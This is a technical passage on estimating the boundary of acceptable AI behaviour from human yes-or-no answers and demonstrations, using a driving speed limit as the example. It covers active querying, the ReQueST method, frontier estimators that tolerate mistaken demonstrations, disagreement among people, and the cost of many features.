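Castro and Nowak also describe a form of bisection for unreliable answers, based on an idea of Horstein's. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.8. The learner first treats every speed from 0 to 1 as equally likely to be the limit, and asks about 0.5. If the answer is yes, the probability that the limit is above 0.5 rises to 0.8. The next question is about 0.69, which splits the new probabilities in half.

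For a similar algorithm by Burnashev and Zigangirov, the average error after n questions is at most

√2 × exp(−nc²/2),

where each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + c. In the example c is 0.3, and the bound falls to 0.01 after about 110 questions. That is far more than the six that ordinary bisection needs with perfect answers, but the error still shrinks exponentially. The mistakes have to be independent, however. Someone who misjudges a clip once may misjudge it again, so the collector should ask different people.

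A more realistic assumption is that answers become less reliable close to the limit. Suppose that at a gap of 0.25, 70% of people object to a speed 0.1 over the limit, but only 52% object to one 0.01 over. Seventeen answers are typically enough to detect the larger majority at the 5% level, but detecting the smaller one takes about 1,700.

Castro and Nowak's results cover this case too. For a twice-smooth frontier, the table shows the factor by which the number of answers must grow to halve the error in the limit's position. In the last two columns, the majority gets smaller closer to the limit, in proportion to the distance from it.

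| Features d | Random, reliable answers | Adaptive, reliable answers | Random, majority shrinks | Adaptive, majority shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 23 | 181 | 91 |

Choosing questions adaptively halves the multiple in every case, and growing disagreement near the limit quadruples it. If opinion is even flatter near the limit, adaptive questions eventually lose their advantage because the answers no longer help choose the next question.

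Their method requires the designer to know how smooth the frontier is and how quickly opinion changes near it. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) points out that nobody knows these quantities in practice, and develops a strategy that adapts to them. Letting people decline to answer, as the labellers in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) can, may also help. If people decline more often near the frontier, their refusals help locate it.

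Mistakes very close to the limit have little effect on the estimate. If someone accepts 0.51 when the limit is 0.5 and every other answer is right, bisection ends at about 0.51. The designer's more important decision is how many people must accept a speed before the AI may use it. If acceptance changes steadily, as in the example, half of people accept a speed of 0.5 at a gap of 0.25, but the speed must drop to 0.3 before 90% accept it.

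### Sorting behaviour that is already on record

A company with thousands of recorded drives may want to find out, without asking about every drive, which ones people accept. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) studies this problem under the assumption of free disposal, which computer scientists call monotonicity.

The cost depends on the *dominance width* w, the size of the largest group of drives in which none is at least as safe as another on every feature. At a single gap w is 1, because speed alone ranks all the drives. For n drives, Tao's algorithm asks on the order of

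w × log₂(1 + n/w)

questions on average. If people's answers fit free disposal perfectly, it classifies every drive correctly. Otherwise, it makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as the best monotone rule.

Ignoring constants, 1,000 drives at one gap take about ten questions. For 10,000 random pairs of gap and speed, the width w is about 200, so about 1,100 questions are enough. But with ten features, the width of 10,000 random drives would be in the thousands, and the collector would have to ask about most of the drives.

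Finding the best rule when answers conflict takes on the order of n questions, even with one feature, because a few answers anywhere in the list can decide which limit fits best. Tao shows that getting within a factor of 1 + ε of the fewest possible mistakes takes about w/ε² questions, up to logarithmic factors. Tightening the tolerance from 100% to 10% therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many questions, unless the collector has asked about every drive before then.

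### Getting a "no" without doing harm

People can reject behaviour that nobody has performed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a method called ReQueST. The method trains a simulator on recorded behaviour, generates short runs in it and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It trains several models of the user's reward on these labels. It looks for four kinds of run: runs on which the models disagree, runs with the highest predicted reward, runs with the lowest, and runs least like anything the user has already labelled. Asking about runs on which the models disagree resembles bisection, since the answer is hard to predict.

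In one test, an agent learned to reach a goal from a corner far from a trap, then had to start beside the trap. Methods that received labels only for runs from the original corner learned nothing about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe position without visiting any. A program supplied the labels, so the test did not show whether people could judge the runs.

Invented behaviour can also be too strange for people to judge. Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST worked best in a car-racing game when its runs followed the simulator's physics, but in the trap test, runs that broke the physics had to be allowed.

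*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide training data for the simulator. Judges spent another 10 person-hours rating the simulated runs, drawing a curve that scored each moment from −1 to 1 instead of answering yes or no.

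In the version with an edge, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard method, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes. When the researchers removed the unsafe runs and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe, so the simulator did not need recordings of falls. ReQueST's agent performed somewhat worse, collecting two of the three apples on average, while the standard method's agent collected all three.

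ReQueST depends partly on near misses, which exist only where danger increases gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where the grip is safe until it opens. They suggest training with plastic cups in such cases. The method also requires people to recognise danger, which may become harder as AI systems find subtler ways to cause harm.

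A person can produce useful near misses faster than ReQueST's search. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a user drives inside the learned simulator and deliberately goes off the road. Ten episodes took about five minutes, while ReQueST's best model needed about four hours of computing to generate its runs. The user then watches pairs of clips and marks each one as safe or unsafe, choosing a favourite only if both are safe.

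Five hundred pairs took about 66 minutes, or eight seconds each. Cars trained this way left the road significantly less often than cars trained on preferences alone, although they also drove more cautiously. The experiments used a video game, and the recordings that trained its simulator already included some unsafe driving.

*SafeDojo* (2026) improves camera-guided robots that follow instructions by having them practice inside a model that predicts video, so the collisions they learn from are simulated.

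None of these methods searches for the frontier as directly as bisection does. A designer could combine them with bisection by having the simulator replay one approach to a car at different speeds. If each answer took eight seconds, the 168 questions in the driving example would take about 22 minutes. This is an inference, and it assumes people judge a simulated gap as they would a real one.

### Labels on whole runs

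Judging a whole run is quicker than judging every moment of it, but a "no" then shows only that something in the run was unacceptable. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) splits runs into segments and asks the judge to reject any segment with at least one unsafe moment. The learner gives every moment the label of its segment, then treats as unsafe any situation that occurs more often in rejected segments than in accepted ones.

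This can forbid harmless behaviour. If a slip road appears in 60 rejected segments and 40 accepted ones, the learner forbids the slip road, even if all the danger came later. Chirra and colleagues prove that with correct labels and enough data on every situation, the learner errs only by forbidding too much, so behaviour that meets the learned limits also meets the true ones. Shorter segments reduce over-forbidding but take more of the judge's time. To save time, the researchers ask the judge only about runs that contain enough unfamiliar situations.

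Stopping a run can show more precisely where it went wrong. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched an AI play Atari games and blocked disastrous moves, such as entering a forbidden zone in Pong. Each block marked one move as unacceptable, and the moves the person let through counted as acceptable. A neural network learned from these decisions to imitate the person and then took over the blocking. The network has to be almost perfect, because missing even one bad move can be disastrous.

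On a road, the timing of an intervention also affects where the learner places the limit. If a car's speed is rising by 0.1 a second and the supervisor brakes half a second after it passes the limit, the recorded limit is 0.05 too high. If a nervous supervisor brakes early, the recorded limit is too low. In a simulator, the collector can pause the run and ask about each speed separately, which avoids both errors.

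### What demonstrations still add

Asking people whether an action is acceptable measures acceptance directly, while a demonstration shows only what someone chose to do. If every driver keeps 0.1 below the limit, ordinary drives will never reveal that margin, but one "yes" to a slightly higher speed will. Asking can also correct a prohibition that the learner wrongly inferred from drivers' habits, such as a ban on passing a parked van on the right.

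However, an accepted clip does not prove that a real car can do what it shows. A demonstration proves that at least one person did it and records how, including the steering and braking. A learner with only yes-or-no answers has to find out what is possible, and how to do it, from another source. This is why Rahtz and colleagues spent sixteen times as many hours on exploration as on judgement, although one simulator can be reused for many tasks.

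People's judgements can also be inconsistent. Chirra and colleagues cite evidence that people are less consistent when they give numbers than when they choose between two labels. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how mistakes affect their method by changing answers at random. The method still worked when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than about 15% were wrong for pairs that included an unsafe clip. A collector with limited time should therefore double-check the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip first.

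How many of these questions a demonstration saves depends on the number of features. At a gap of 0.25, an ordinary drive at 0.4 saves only one of the seven questions needed to find the limit. But if there are ten independent features and people accept only the middle half of each one's range, only one random combination in 1,024 is acceptable. Without a demonstration, a collector might ask about a thousand combinations before hearing the first "yes".

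## Mistaken demonstrations: the cost of collecting close to the line

People who try to drive exactly at a limit will sometimes go over it. If someone records such a run as acceptable, the free disposal hull (FDH) and the data envelopment analysis (DEA) hull both expand to include it. Later correct demonstrations cannot undo the mistake, because new data can only enlarge a hull.

### One demonstration over the limit

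Suppose the learner has enough correct demonstrations that its estimate matches the true limit, √x. Someone then adds the tailgater from the first section, with a gap of 0.25 and a speed of 0.7.

| Gap | True limit | FDH | DEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The FDH now permits a forbidden area about 3% of the size of the acceptable set. DEA also averages the tailgater with correct demonstrations on either side, so its limit is too high at almost every gap above 0.04, and the forbidden area it permits rises to 11%.

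Statisticians describe this weakness with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of a sample that must be replaced with arbitrary values to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Daouia and Gijbels show in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* that the breakdown point is 1/n for both hulls, so replacing a single demonstration is enough.

### Small mistakes add up

Small misjudgements are common, even if gross errors like the tailgater's are rare. Suppose n people each try to show the highest acceptable speed at a random gap, and their errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.02. About half of them will then go slightly too fast.

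The FDH estimate at x = 0.25 exceeds 0.5 + t if any demonstration with a gap of 0.25 or less has a speed above 0.5 + t. The frontier has slope 1 there, so at a gap shorter by v the limit is lower by about v, and the error has to exceed t + v. Adding up this chance over all v gives

chance per demonstration ≈ σL(t/σ), where L(z) = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and L is the *unit normal loss function*. The chance that none of the n demonstrations exceeds 0.5 + t is about exp(−nσL(t/σ)). The median overshoot is the value of t that makes this chance one half, which happens when nσL(t/σ) = ln 2.

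With 100 demonstrations, nσ is 2, so L must be 0.35 and t is about 0.002. The median overshoot is 0.028 with 1,000 demonstrations and 0.046 with 10,000. Without mistakes, 10,000 edge demonstrations would leave an average shortfall of only 0.0001. More data makes the estimate worse because the FDH keeps the fastest demonstration near each gap, and the fastest of many is usually one of the worst mistakes.

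The result for 100 demonstrations looks good only because the gaps between demonstrations happen to lower the estimate about as much as the mistakes raise it. The estimate is still above the true limit in 55% of samples.

### Asking for a margin

A collector can ask demonstrators to stay a little below the limit. If everyone lowers their speed by m, the estimate also falls by m. This reduces over-permitting and increases over-forbidding by the same amount, so the collector has to choose how much of each to accept. The table shows the margin m that limits the chance of over-permitting to 5% at x = 0.25.

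| Demonstrations | Median overshoot, no margin | Margin needed | Median shortfall with that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.016 |

The margin has to grow with the dataset. A fixed margin of 0.05 leaves the typical estimate 0.048 too low with 100 demonstrations, but by about 17,000 demonstrations half of all estimates are over the limit again. With a million, the median overshoot is 0.023.

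A designer could instead subtract the margin from the finished estimate, which has the same effect on the limit and is easy to adjust as data arrive. Asking demonstrators to keep the margin means fewer of them break the limit on a real road, but it works as planned only if they all understand "a little below" the same way.

### Leaving out the fastest demonstrations

Another remedy is to stop requiring that the estimate contain every demonstration. Economists have developed two versions of this idea, called partial frontiers. Both start with the demonstrations whose gaps are no longer than x. (Applying them to drivers is again an inference.)

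Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001) proposed the *order-m frontier* in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*. In driving terms, the learner draws m of these demonstrations at random, with replacement, and notes the highest speed. The estimated limit is the average of this highest speed over all possible draws. As m increases, the estimate approaches the FDH.

Suppose 100 demonstrations qualify and m is 25. A draw includes the fastest one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. If a mistake raises its speed from 0.5 to 0.7, the order-25 estimate rises by 22% of the difference, or 0.044, while the FDH rises by the full 0.2. But if someone types 70 instead of 0.7, the order-25 estimate rises by more than 15. Daouia and Gijbels prove that the breakdown point is still 1/n for any m.

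Aragon, Daouia and Thomas-Agnan (2003), in another paper called *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, use a quantile instead of an average. Their *order-α frontier* is the lowest speed that at least a share α of the qualifying demonstrations stay at or below. With 100 qualifying demonstrations and α = 0.95, the learner ignores the top five speeds, so five mistakes of any size cannot raise the limit above the fastest correct demonstration, but six can raise it by any amount.

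Daouia and Gijbels show that the order-m frontier is the mean of the highest speed in a draw of m, and that the order-α frontier is its median when α is (1/2)^(1/m), which is 0.973 for m = 25. The median resists a few wild values better, but the mean varies less from sample to sample. Once there are too many mistakes for the median to resist, it also moves towards them faster than the mean does. Daouia and Gijbels recommend computing both frontiers and checking whether they lead to similar conclusions. A large difference between them can reveal an isolated outlier, which the collector could then show to other people.

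In the example with small misjudgements, a 95% quantile frontier works well at x = 0.25. It settles at about 0.492 and stays there as more data arrives. With 1,000 demonstrations the estimate is above the true limit in about 7% of samples, and with 10,000 this almost never happens.

### What partial frontiers give up

Both partial frontiers converge quickly, at rate n^(-1/2) for any number of features, but for a fixed m or α they don't converge to the true limit. If no demonstration is a mistake, they converge to a value below it, by an amount that depends on where the demonstrations lie. At x = 0.25, the 95% quantile frontier ends up 0.013 too low when every demonstration is exactly on the limit, 0.094 when they are uniform over the acceptable set, and 0.17 for the cautious drivers with an edge exponent of 1. Trimming therefore lowers the estimate much less in a dataset of edge demonstrations.

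A quantile frontier also depends on how often people drive slowly. If 100 drivers add correct but slow demonstrations at short gaps, the learner will ignore the top ten speeds instead of the top five. The estimated limit will then fall, which cannot happen with a hull when the added data are correct.

The same α can be too cautious at one gap and too permissive at another. With errors of 0.02, about 3% of the qualifying edge demonstrations exceed the limit at a gap of 0.25, and about 8% do at a gap of 0.04. Ignoring the top 5% is enough at the longer gap, but at the shorter one it leaves the estimated limit about 0.007 too high. Short gaps also give less protection against gross errors, because fewer demonstrations qualify. As a share of the whole dataset, the breakdown point is about 1.25% at a gap of 0.25 and 0.2% at 0.04. Additional features in which larger values are safer lower the breakdown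 point further.

Neither method guarantees that the estimated limit rises with the gap, so the estimates can violate free disposal. A cautious designer can restore free disposal by setting the limit at each gap to the lowest estimate for that gap or any longer one.

If the designer expects only a few gross errors, the learner can ignore a fixed number of top speeds instead of a fixed share. Daouia and colleagues prove that the estimate still approaches the true limit at the same rate as the FDH. With uniform demonstrations and two features, ignoring the top speed makes the mean shortfall 1.5 times as large, and ignoring the top five makes it 2.7 times as large. But if one demonstration in 200 is a gross error, a dataset with more than about 1,000 qualifying demonstrations will contain more than five errors, so ignoring five will not be enough.

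### Separating mistakes from caution

*Stochastic frontier models* treat each recorded speed as the result of two things, caution and error. Economists usually write them as

Y = τ(x) × exp(−U) × exp(V),

where τ(x) is the limit, U is a shortfall that is never negative, and V is an error that can go either way. Some demonstrations may therefore lie above the estimated limit, and the model attributes the excess to V.

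The learner sees only the combined result of errors and shortfalls, so it needs some way to tell them apart. Errors are usually assumed to be symmetric, while shortfalls go only one way and make the data lopsided. The more lopsided the data, the larger the shortfalls must be.

How much larger depends on the assumed shape of the shortfalls. Suppose that recorded speeds at a gap of 0.25 have a mean of 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.14 and a third central moment, which measures lopsidedness, of −0.002. In a simpler version of the model, which adds the shortfall and error instead of multiplying them, an exponential distribution for the shortfalls gives an average shortfall of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5. If the shortfalls instead follow the positive half of a normal distribution, the same three numbers give an average shortfall of 0.167 and a limit of 0.567, so the designer's choice of distribution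 changes the speed limit by 13%.

*Efficiency measurement in the stochastic frontier model* makes this criticism in general terms, arguing that these models cannot measure absolute efficiency because the assumed shape of the errors determines a key parameter. This may not matter much to an economist who only wants to rank firms, but a speed limit has to be right in absolute terms.

Kneip, Simar and Van Keilegom (2012), in *Boundary estimation in the presence of measurement error with unknown variance*, remove some of the assumptions by estimating the frontier, the distribution of the shortfalls and the size of the errors from the data. They must still assume that V is normal, because otherwise their model could not separate the errors from the shortfalls.

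One of their simulations uses the same square-root frontier as the driving example. In driving terms, the average driver goes at three-quarters of the limit, and errors change the recorded speeds by about 7%. The fit was good with only 100 observations, and the mean squared error was 30% to 50% of that of an earlier method by Hall and Simar. However, the method does not protect against over-permitting, because its estimate can fall on either side of the true limit.

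### How much slower learning becomes

In large samples, normally distributed errors greatly slow learning. Kneip and colleagues prove that the error of their estimate shrinks like (log n)^(-1/2), or like (log n)^(-3/2) if the distribution of shortfalls is smooth and the method uses that smoothness.

Brunel, Klusowski and Yang (2018), in *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements*, estimate a convex set from n points whose features all carry normal error with known standard deviation σ. For each of many directions, their method finds the most extreme point and subtracts σ√(2 ln n), roughly the largest error to expect among n points. The largest distance between the estimated and true sets shrinks at the rate log log n/√(log n).

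Of the 1,000 noisy edge demonstrations, about 250 have gaps of 0.25 or less, so the correction is 0.02 × √(2 ln 250), or 0.066. This is larger than the typical overshoot of 0.028, because most of the 250 have gaps too short to matter. The corrected limit is therefore typically 0.038 too low, and with 10,000 demonstrations it is still 0.033 too low.

Brunel and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks much faster than 1/(log n)² with n demonstrations. Their proof compares two convex sets whose boundaries have tiny ripples in opposite directions. With k ripples, the sets can differ by about 1/k² and both remain convex. But normally distributed errors blur the ripples, so the difference between the two distributions of recorded data shrinks almost exponentially in k. The number of demonstrations needed to tell the sets apart therefore grows almost exponentially in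 k. With n demonstrations, the learner can detect only about log n ripples, so it can miss a difference of about 1/(log n)².

Errors with a known maximum size are much less harmful. If they are uniformly distributed within a ball of known radius, the learner can subtract that radius from the most extreme point in each direction. With d features and n demonstrations, the estimation error then shrinks like n^(-2/(3d+1)), ignoring a log log n factor.

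The table shows how many demonstrations it would take to halve the error left by the first 1,000, ignoring constants.

| Errors in the demonstrations | Rate | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, unknown size | (log n)^(-1/2) | 1 trillion |
| Normal, unknown size, smooth shortfalls | (log n)^(-3/2) | 58,000 |
| Bounded, known size, two features | n^(-2/7) | 11,300 |
| None, two features, DEA | n^(-2/3) | 2,800 |

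These rates matter most to a designer who needs an error much smaller than σ. When σ is 0.02, even the uncorrected FDH is typically off by less than 0.05 after 10,000 demonstrations, which may be good enough for some purposes. If it isn't, making each demonstration more accurate will help far more than collecting extra ones of the same quality.

### Repeating the same demonstration

The simplest way to make demonstrations more accurate is to repeat them and average the results before building the hull. If r people independently try to show the limit at the same gap, the standard deviation of their average is σ/√r.

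Suppose a collector can collect 10,000 edge demonstrations. If each comes from a different gap, the FDH has a median overshoot of 0.046. If the collector instead chooses 100 random gaps and averages 100 demonstrations at each, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.002. The FDH built from these averages has a median shortfall of about 0.007 at x = 0.25 and exceeds the limit in only 8% of samples.

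This works because everyone is aiming at the same point. Averaging ordinary drives would mix fast and slow drivers and give a limit that is far too low. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, such as a speedometer that reads too low.

CoCoRL, which builds its hull from whole policies, relies on repetition too, because it has to average each policy's features over many runs. Lindner and colleagues give a bound on the number of runs per policy that keeps the chance of exceeding any threshold by more than ε below δ. With d features, c limits, k policies and a discount factor γ, the bound is

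d × log(ck/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)).

This can be too low. A run's total cost can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), and for totals with that range Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, requires

log(ck/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

With two features, three limits, 20 policies, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the published formula gives about 280 runs per policy and the corrected one about 1,400. Halving ε takes four times as many runs. But increasing the number of policies from 20 to 2,000 takes only 65% more runs of each, which is enough to keep errors from accumulating in the larger hull.

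Lindner and colleagues also describe a more cautious option, the *guaranteed hull*. The learner draws a confidence region around each policy's estimated features and permits only points that are in the hull for all feature values within those regions. This removes the tolerance ε, although there is still a small probability that the regions miss the true values. The guaranteed hull takes more computation and can forbid much acceptable behaviour.

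### When people draw the line in different places

Repetition also helps a collector distinguish mistakes from disagreement. If each person's speeds vary by 0.02 from one attempt to the next, but the averages vary by 0.1 between people, most of the variation comes from disagreement about the limit.

In the earlier example with yes-or-no answers, half of people accepted a speed of 0.5 at a gap of 0.25 and 90% accepted 0.3, as would happen if personal limits were spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If each person demonstrates their own limit perfectly, the fastest of ten demonstrations averages 0.705, a speed that only 9% of the population accepts. The fastest of 100 averages 0.745, which 1% accepts. The hull extends to the most permissive person's demonstration, and that person is likely to be more extreme when the collector consults more people.

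A learner that assumes convexity can even permit behaviour that nobody accepts. Suppose one person accepts policies that score up to 1 for following too closely and up to 4 for speeding, while another accepts up to 4 for following too closely and up to 1 for speeding. They demonstrate (1, 4) and (4, 1). The convex hull of these demonstrations also contains the policy halfway between them, (2.5, 2.5), which both people reject. CoCoRL's safety guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that all demonstrators share the same limits.

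To avoid this, the designer can build a separate hull for each person and then decide how to combine them. This is an inference from the theory of single hulls. There are several ways to do it:

- **Permit what everyone accepts.** The learner permits only the points that lie in every person's hull. If each hull is correct for its owner, nobody in the sample will object. But the permitted set shrinks with each new person. In the example, the limit averages 0.295 with ten people and 0.255 with 100, so one very nervous driver can slow every car. Someone who gave only a few demonstrations has the same effect, because their hull is small whatever they would accept.
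- **Permit what most people accept.** The learner permits a point if it lies in at least, say, 90% of the hulls. With enough people, the limit in the example settles near 0.3, and a few eccentric people hardly change it. The designer has to choose the percentage and accept that up to 10% of people will object to some of what the AI does. The learner should count people and not demonstrations, or a courier with a thousand trips will outvote everybody else. It should also not average points after combining the hulls, because the result may not be convex. In the example with two people, half of them accept each demonstrated policy but neither accepts the mixture.
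- **Keep separate limits for separate groups.** A designer could learn one limit for each country, for example, and apply it there. This respects differences that a single limit would ignore, but each group has less data. If five groups of equal size share a set of uniform demonstrations, the FDH's error with two features is about 2.2 times as large in each. The designer also has to decide whose limit applies when a car from one group drives among people from another.

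Averaging everyone's demonstrations works well for mistakes but is a poor choice here, because it would set the limit at 0.5, which half of people would consider too fast.

Some apparent disagreement comes from a feature the learner does not measure. If people accept 0.6 on dry roads and 0.4 on wet ones, recording the weather resolves the conflict without overruling anyone.

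## Many features, and the case of language models

Recording the weather as a feature can settle a disagreement about wet roads, but every added feature makes the frontier harder to learn. The table uses the convergence rates from earlier sections to show the factor by which the number of demonstrations must grow to halve the error. "Interior" demonstrations are spread evenly over the acceptable set, and "edge" demonstrations over the frontier.

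| Features d | FDH, interior: 2^d | FDH, edge: 2^(d−1) | Convex hull, interior: 2^((d+1)/2) | Convex hull, edge: 2^((d−1)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 45 | 23 |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 560 trillion | 47 million | 24 million |

The last column rests on the rate that Hoehner gives for smooth, curved sets.

Edge placement halves the number in every row. A valid convexity assumption divides it by 2^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of features. That is 1.4 with two features, 4 with five and 24 million with fifty. Edge placement therefore reduces the number more with two features, both reduce it equally with three, and convexity reduces it more with four or more. However, a mistaken convexity assumption makes the learner permit forbidden behaviour, which correct edge demonstrations never do.

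With fifty features, the error falls slowly even for the convex hull with edge demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations reduces that error by 2.8%, compared with 1.4% for the FDH with interior demonstrations.

Simar and Wilson also express the problem as an *effective parametric sample size*. If the error shrinks like n^(-r), then n observations are worth about n^(2r) observations in a simpler problem where the error shrinks like n^(-1/2). With five features, 1,000 demonstrations are worth about 16 under FDH, 100 under DEA, and the full 1,000 for a convex hull of edge demonstrations. With fifty features, 1,000 demonstrations are worth between one and two in all four columns of the table.

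### How little of the set a hull covers

Convergence rates describe what happens once the estimate is already close to the truth. With many features, a collector may never get that far.

Suppose the acceptable set is a ball of radius 1 and the learner has N demonstrations anywhere in it. For each demonstration x, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the set to x. These smaller balls cover the convex hull of the demonstrations. With the centre as the origin, a point z is in the ball for x exactly when z·x ≥ z·z. If a point z in the hull were in none of the balls, z·x would be less than z·z for every demonstration x, and so for every weighted average of demonstrations. But z is itself such an average, so z·z would be less than z·z, which is impossible.

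Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2^d of the whole. The hull therefore covers at most N/2^d of the acceptable set. With fifty features, a million demonstrations cover less than a billionth of it, even if all of them are optimally placed on the frontier.

Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved a related theorem in 1988 about N random points in a ball. It is almost certain that no point lies inside the hull of the others if N is somewhat below 2^(d/2), and that at least one does if N is somewhat above it. The first part follows from the bound above, because each point has a chance of at most N/2^d of landing inside the hull of the rest, so the expected number inside is at most N²/2^d. With fifty features, a collector could gather ten million random demonstrations and still have a better than 90% chance that none was a mixture of the others.

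The next point will probably land inside the hull only when N is far larger than this threshold. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) credits Pivovarov with showing that the hull fills most of a ball only after roughly d^(d/2) points, or about 3 × 10^42 with fifty features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) restates the theorem as if passing the threshold were enough.

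Sets with flat faces are easier. *Random Volumes* reports that the number of points needed grows only exponentially for a cube and for a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, who proved the result for the cube, found that with d features the number grows like 2.14^d if the points are drawn at random from the whole cube and like 1.21^d if they are drawn at random from its corners. With fifty features, ignoring smaller factors, that is about 3 × 10^16 points from the whole cube or 16,000 from its corners. Demonstrations at corners can therefore make an otherwise infeasible task feasible, if the acceptable set has corners and people can find them.

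Spreading interior demonstrations differently does not help nearly as much. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that the number of demonstrations needed grows at least exponentially with the number of features for every log-concave density on a convex set. These densities include the uniform one and many that thin out towards the edge.

But volume can make the loss look worse than it is. In fifty dimensions, a ball of radius 0.986 has half the volume of a ball of radius 1, so a learner that is 1.4% too strict in every direction misses half of the set. A designer will usually care more about how much of what people actually do falls outside the estimate.

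Balestriero and colleagues measured this for pictures. They described each picture by 512 numbers taken from a trained neural network, kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random, and counted how many new pictures fell inside the convex hull of the training pictures.

| Pictures | Training pictures | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
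| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

If these million pictures were demonstrations, a learner that used 30 features and permitted only what lies inside their hull would forbid 99% of new ImageNet pictures, even though the new pictures come from the same source.

A simple underlying structure in the data helps only if it is flat. In the driving example, a single number, the gap, fully describes any demonstration exactly on the limit, but because the limit is curved, no such demonstration is a mixture of others. Balestriero and colleagues found the same for points on a path through many dimensions. When they confined the points to a flat four-dimensional space instead, adding dimensions around it made no difference. Adding a feature that is an exact weighted sum of others therefore doesn't change whether a point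 lies inside the convex hull.

They also warn against judging coverage from a picture. No corner of a cube is a mixture of the other corners, but when they used eight popular methods to plot the corners of high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions, many corners appeared to be surrounded by others.

### Less cautious learners

A learner that is willing to permit some undemonstrated behaviour can do better than the hull, but it may still need an enormous number of examples. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, studied a learner that receives random points from a convex set and can also ask yes-or-no questions about any point it likes. To have an even chance of learning the set to within a relative error ε, it needs at least

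2^(c√(d/ε))

points and questions in total for the hardest sets, where c is a constant. The theorem covers errors between 8/d and 1/8. It does not give c, so a collector cannot calculate an actual number from it, but quadrupling the number of features squares the bound.

The proof uses shapes that look alike almost everywhere. An octahedron has eight triangular faces, and adding low pyramids to any combination of them keeps the shape convex, which gives 256 different convex shapes. The n-dimensional version has 2^n faces. A random point that lands in a pyramid shows that the pyramid is there, and a question can check for one particular pyramid. A fifty-dimensional version has about a quadrillion faces, so a million points and a million questions leave almost all of them unchecked.

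These pyramids make up only a small part of the volume, so a learner could ignore them and still have a small error. Goyal and Rademacher therefore combine several such shapes into one with more dimensions. Small differences between the parts multiply, until two of the combined shapes share little volume.

Edge demonstrations would not solve this, because a demonstration at the tip of a pyramid settles that whole pyramid but no others. However, these shapes do not satisfy free disposal, and real limits may be much simpler. Goyal and Rademacher cite an efficient method by Frieze and colleagues for learning any parallelepiped (a box that may be tilted and skewed). A designer with many features will usually gain more from better features, or from a justified assumption about the shape of the set, than from more demonstrations.

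### Combining features

Economists often reduce the number of features by combining those that rise and fall together. Large hospitals tend to have more doctors, nurses and beds, so replacing these counts with a single measure of size may lose little information.

Simar and Wilson describe a way to derive the weights from the data. The analyst calculates the average product of every pair of inputs, arranges these in a matrix and uses its main eigenvector as the weights. Suppose two inputs are scaled so that each has an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.96. The matrix then has eigenvalues of 1.96 and 0.04, and its main eigenvector weights both inputs equally. Their sum keeps 1.96/2, or 98%, of the inputs' combined average square. The analyst can treat the outputs the same way.

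*Dimension reduction in nonparametric models of production* (Wilson, 2018) proposes three diagnostics for deciding when combining features is worthwhile. In simulations, combining features often reduced the estimation error despite the lost information. It also made the FDH a practical alternative to DEA, so analysts with few features have less reason to assume convexity. For the FDH, going from five features to two raises the effective size of a sample of 1,000 from 16 to 1,000.

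Applying this to demonstrations is an inference. Combining features can also break the guarantee against over-permitting, a danger that matters less to economists. Suppose the features include the gaps in front of and behind a car, and the designer replaces them with their sum. After a demonstration with gaps of 0.5 in front and 0.5 behind, the learner will permit a gap of 0.02 in front if there is 0.98 behind.

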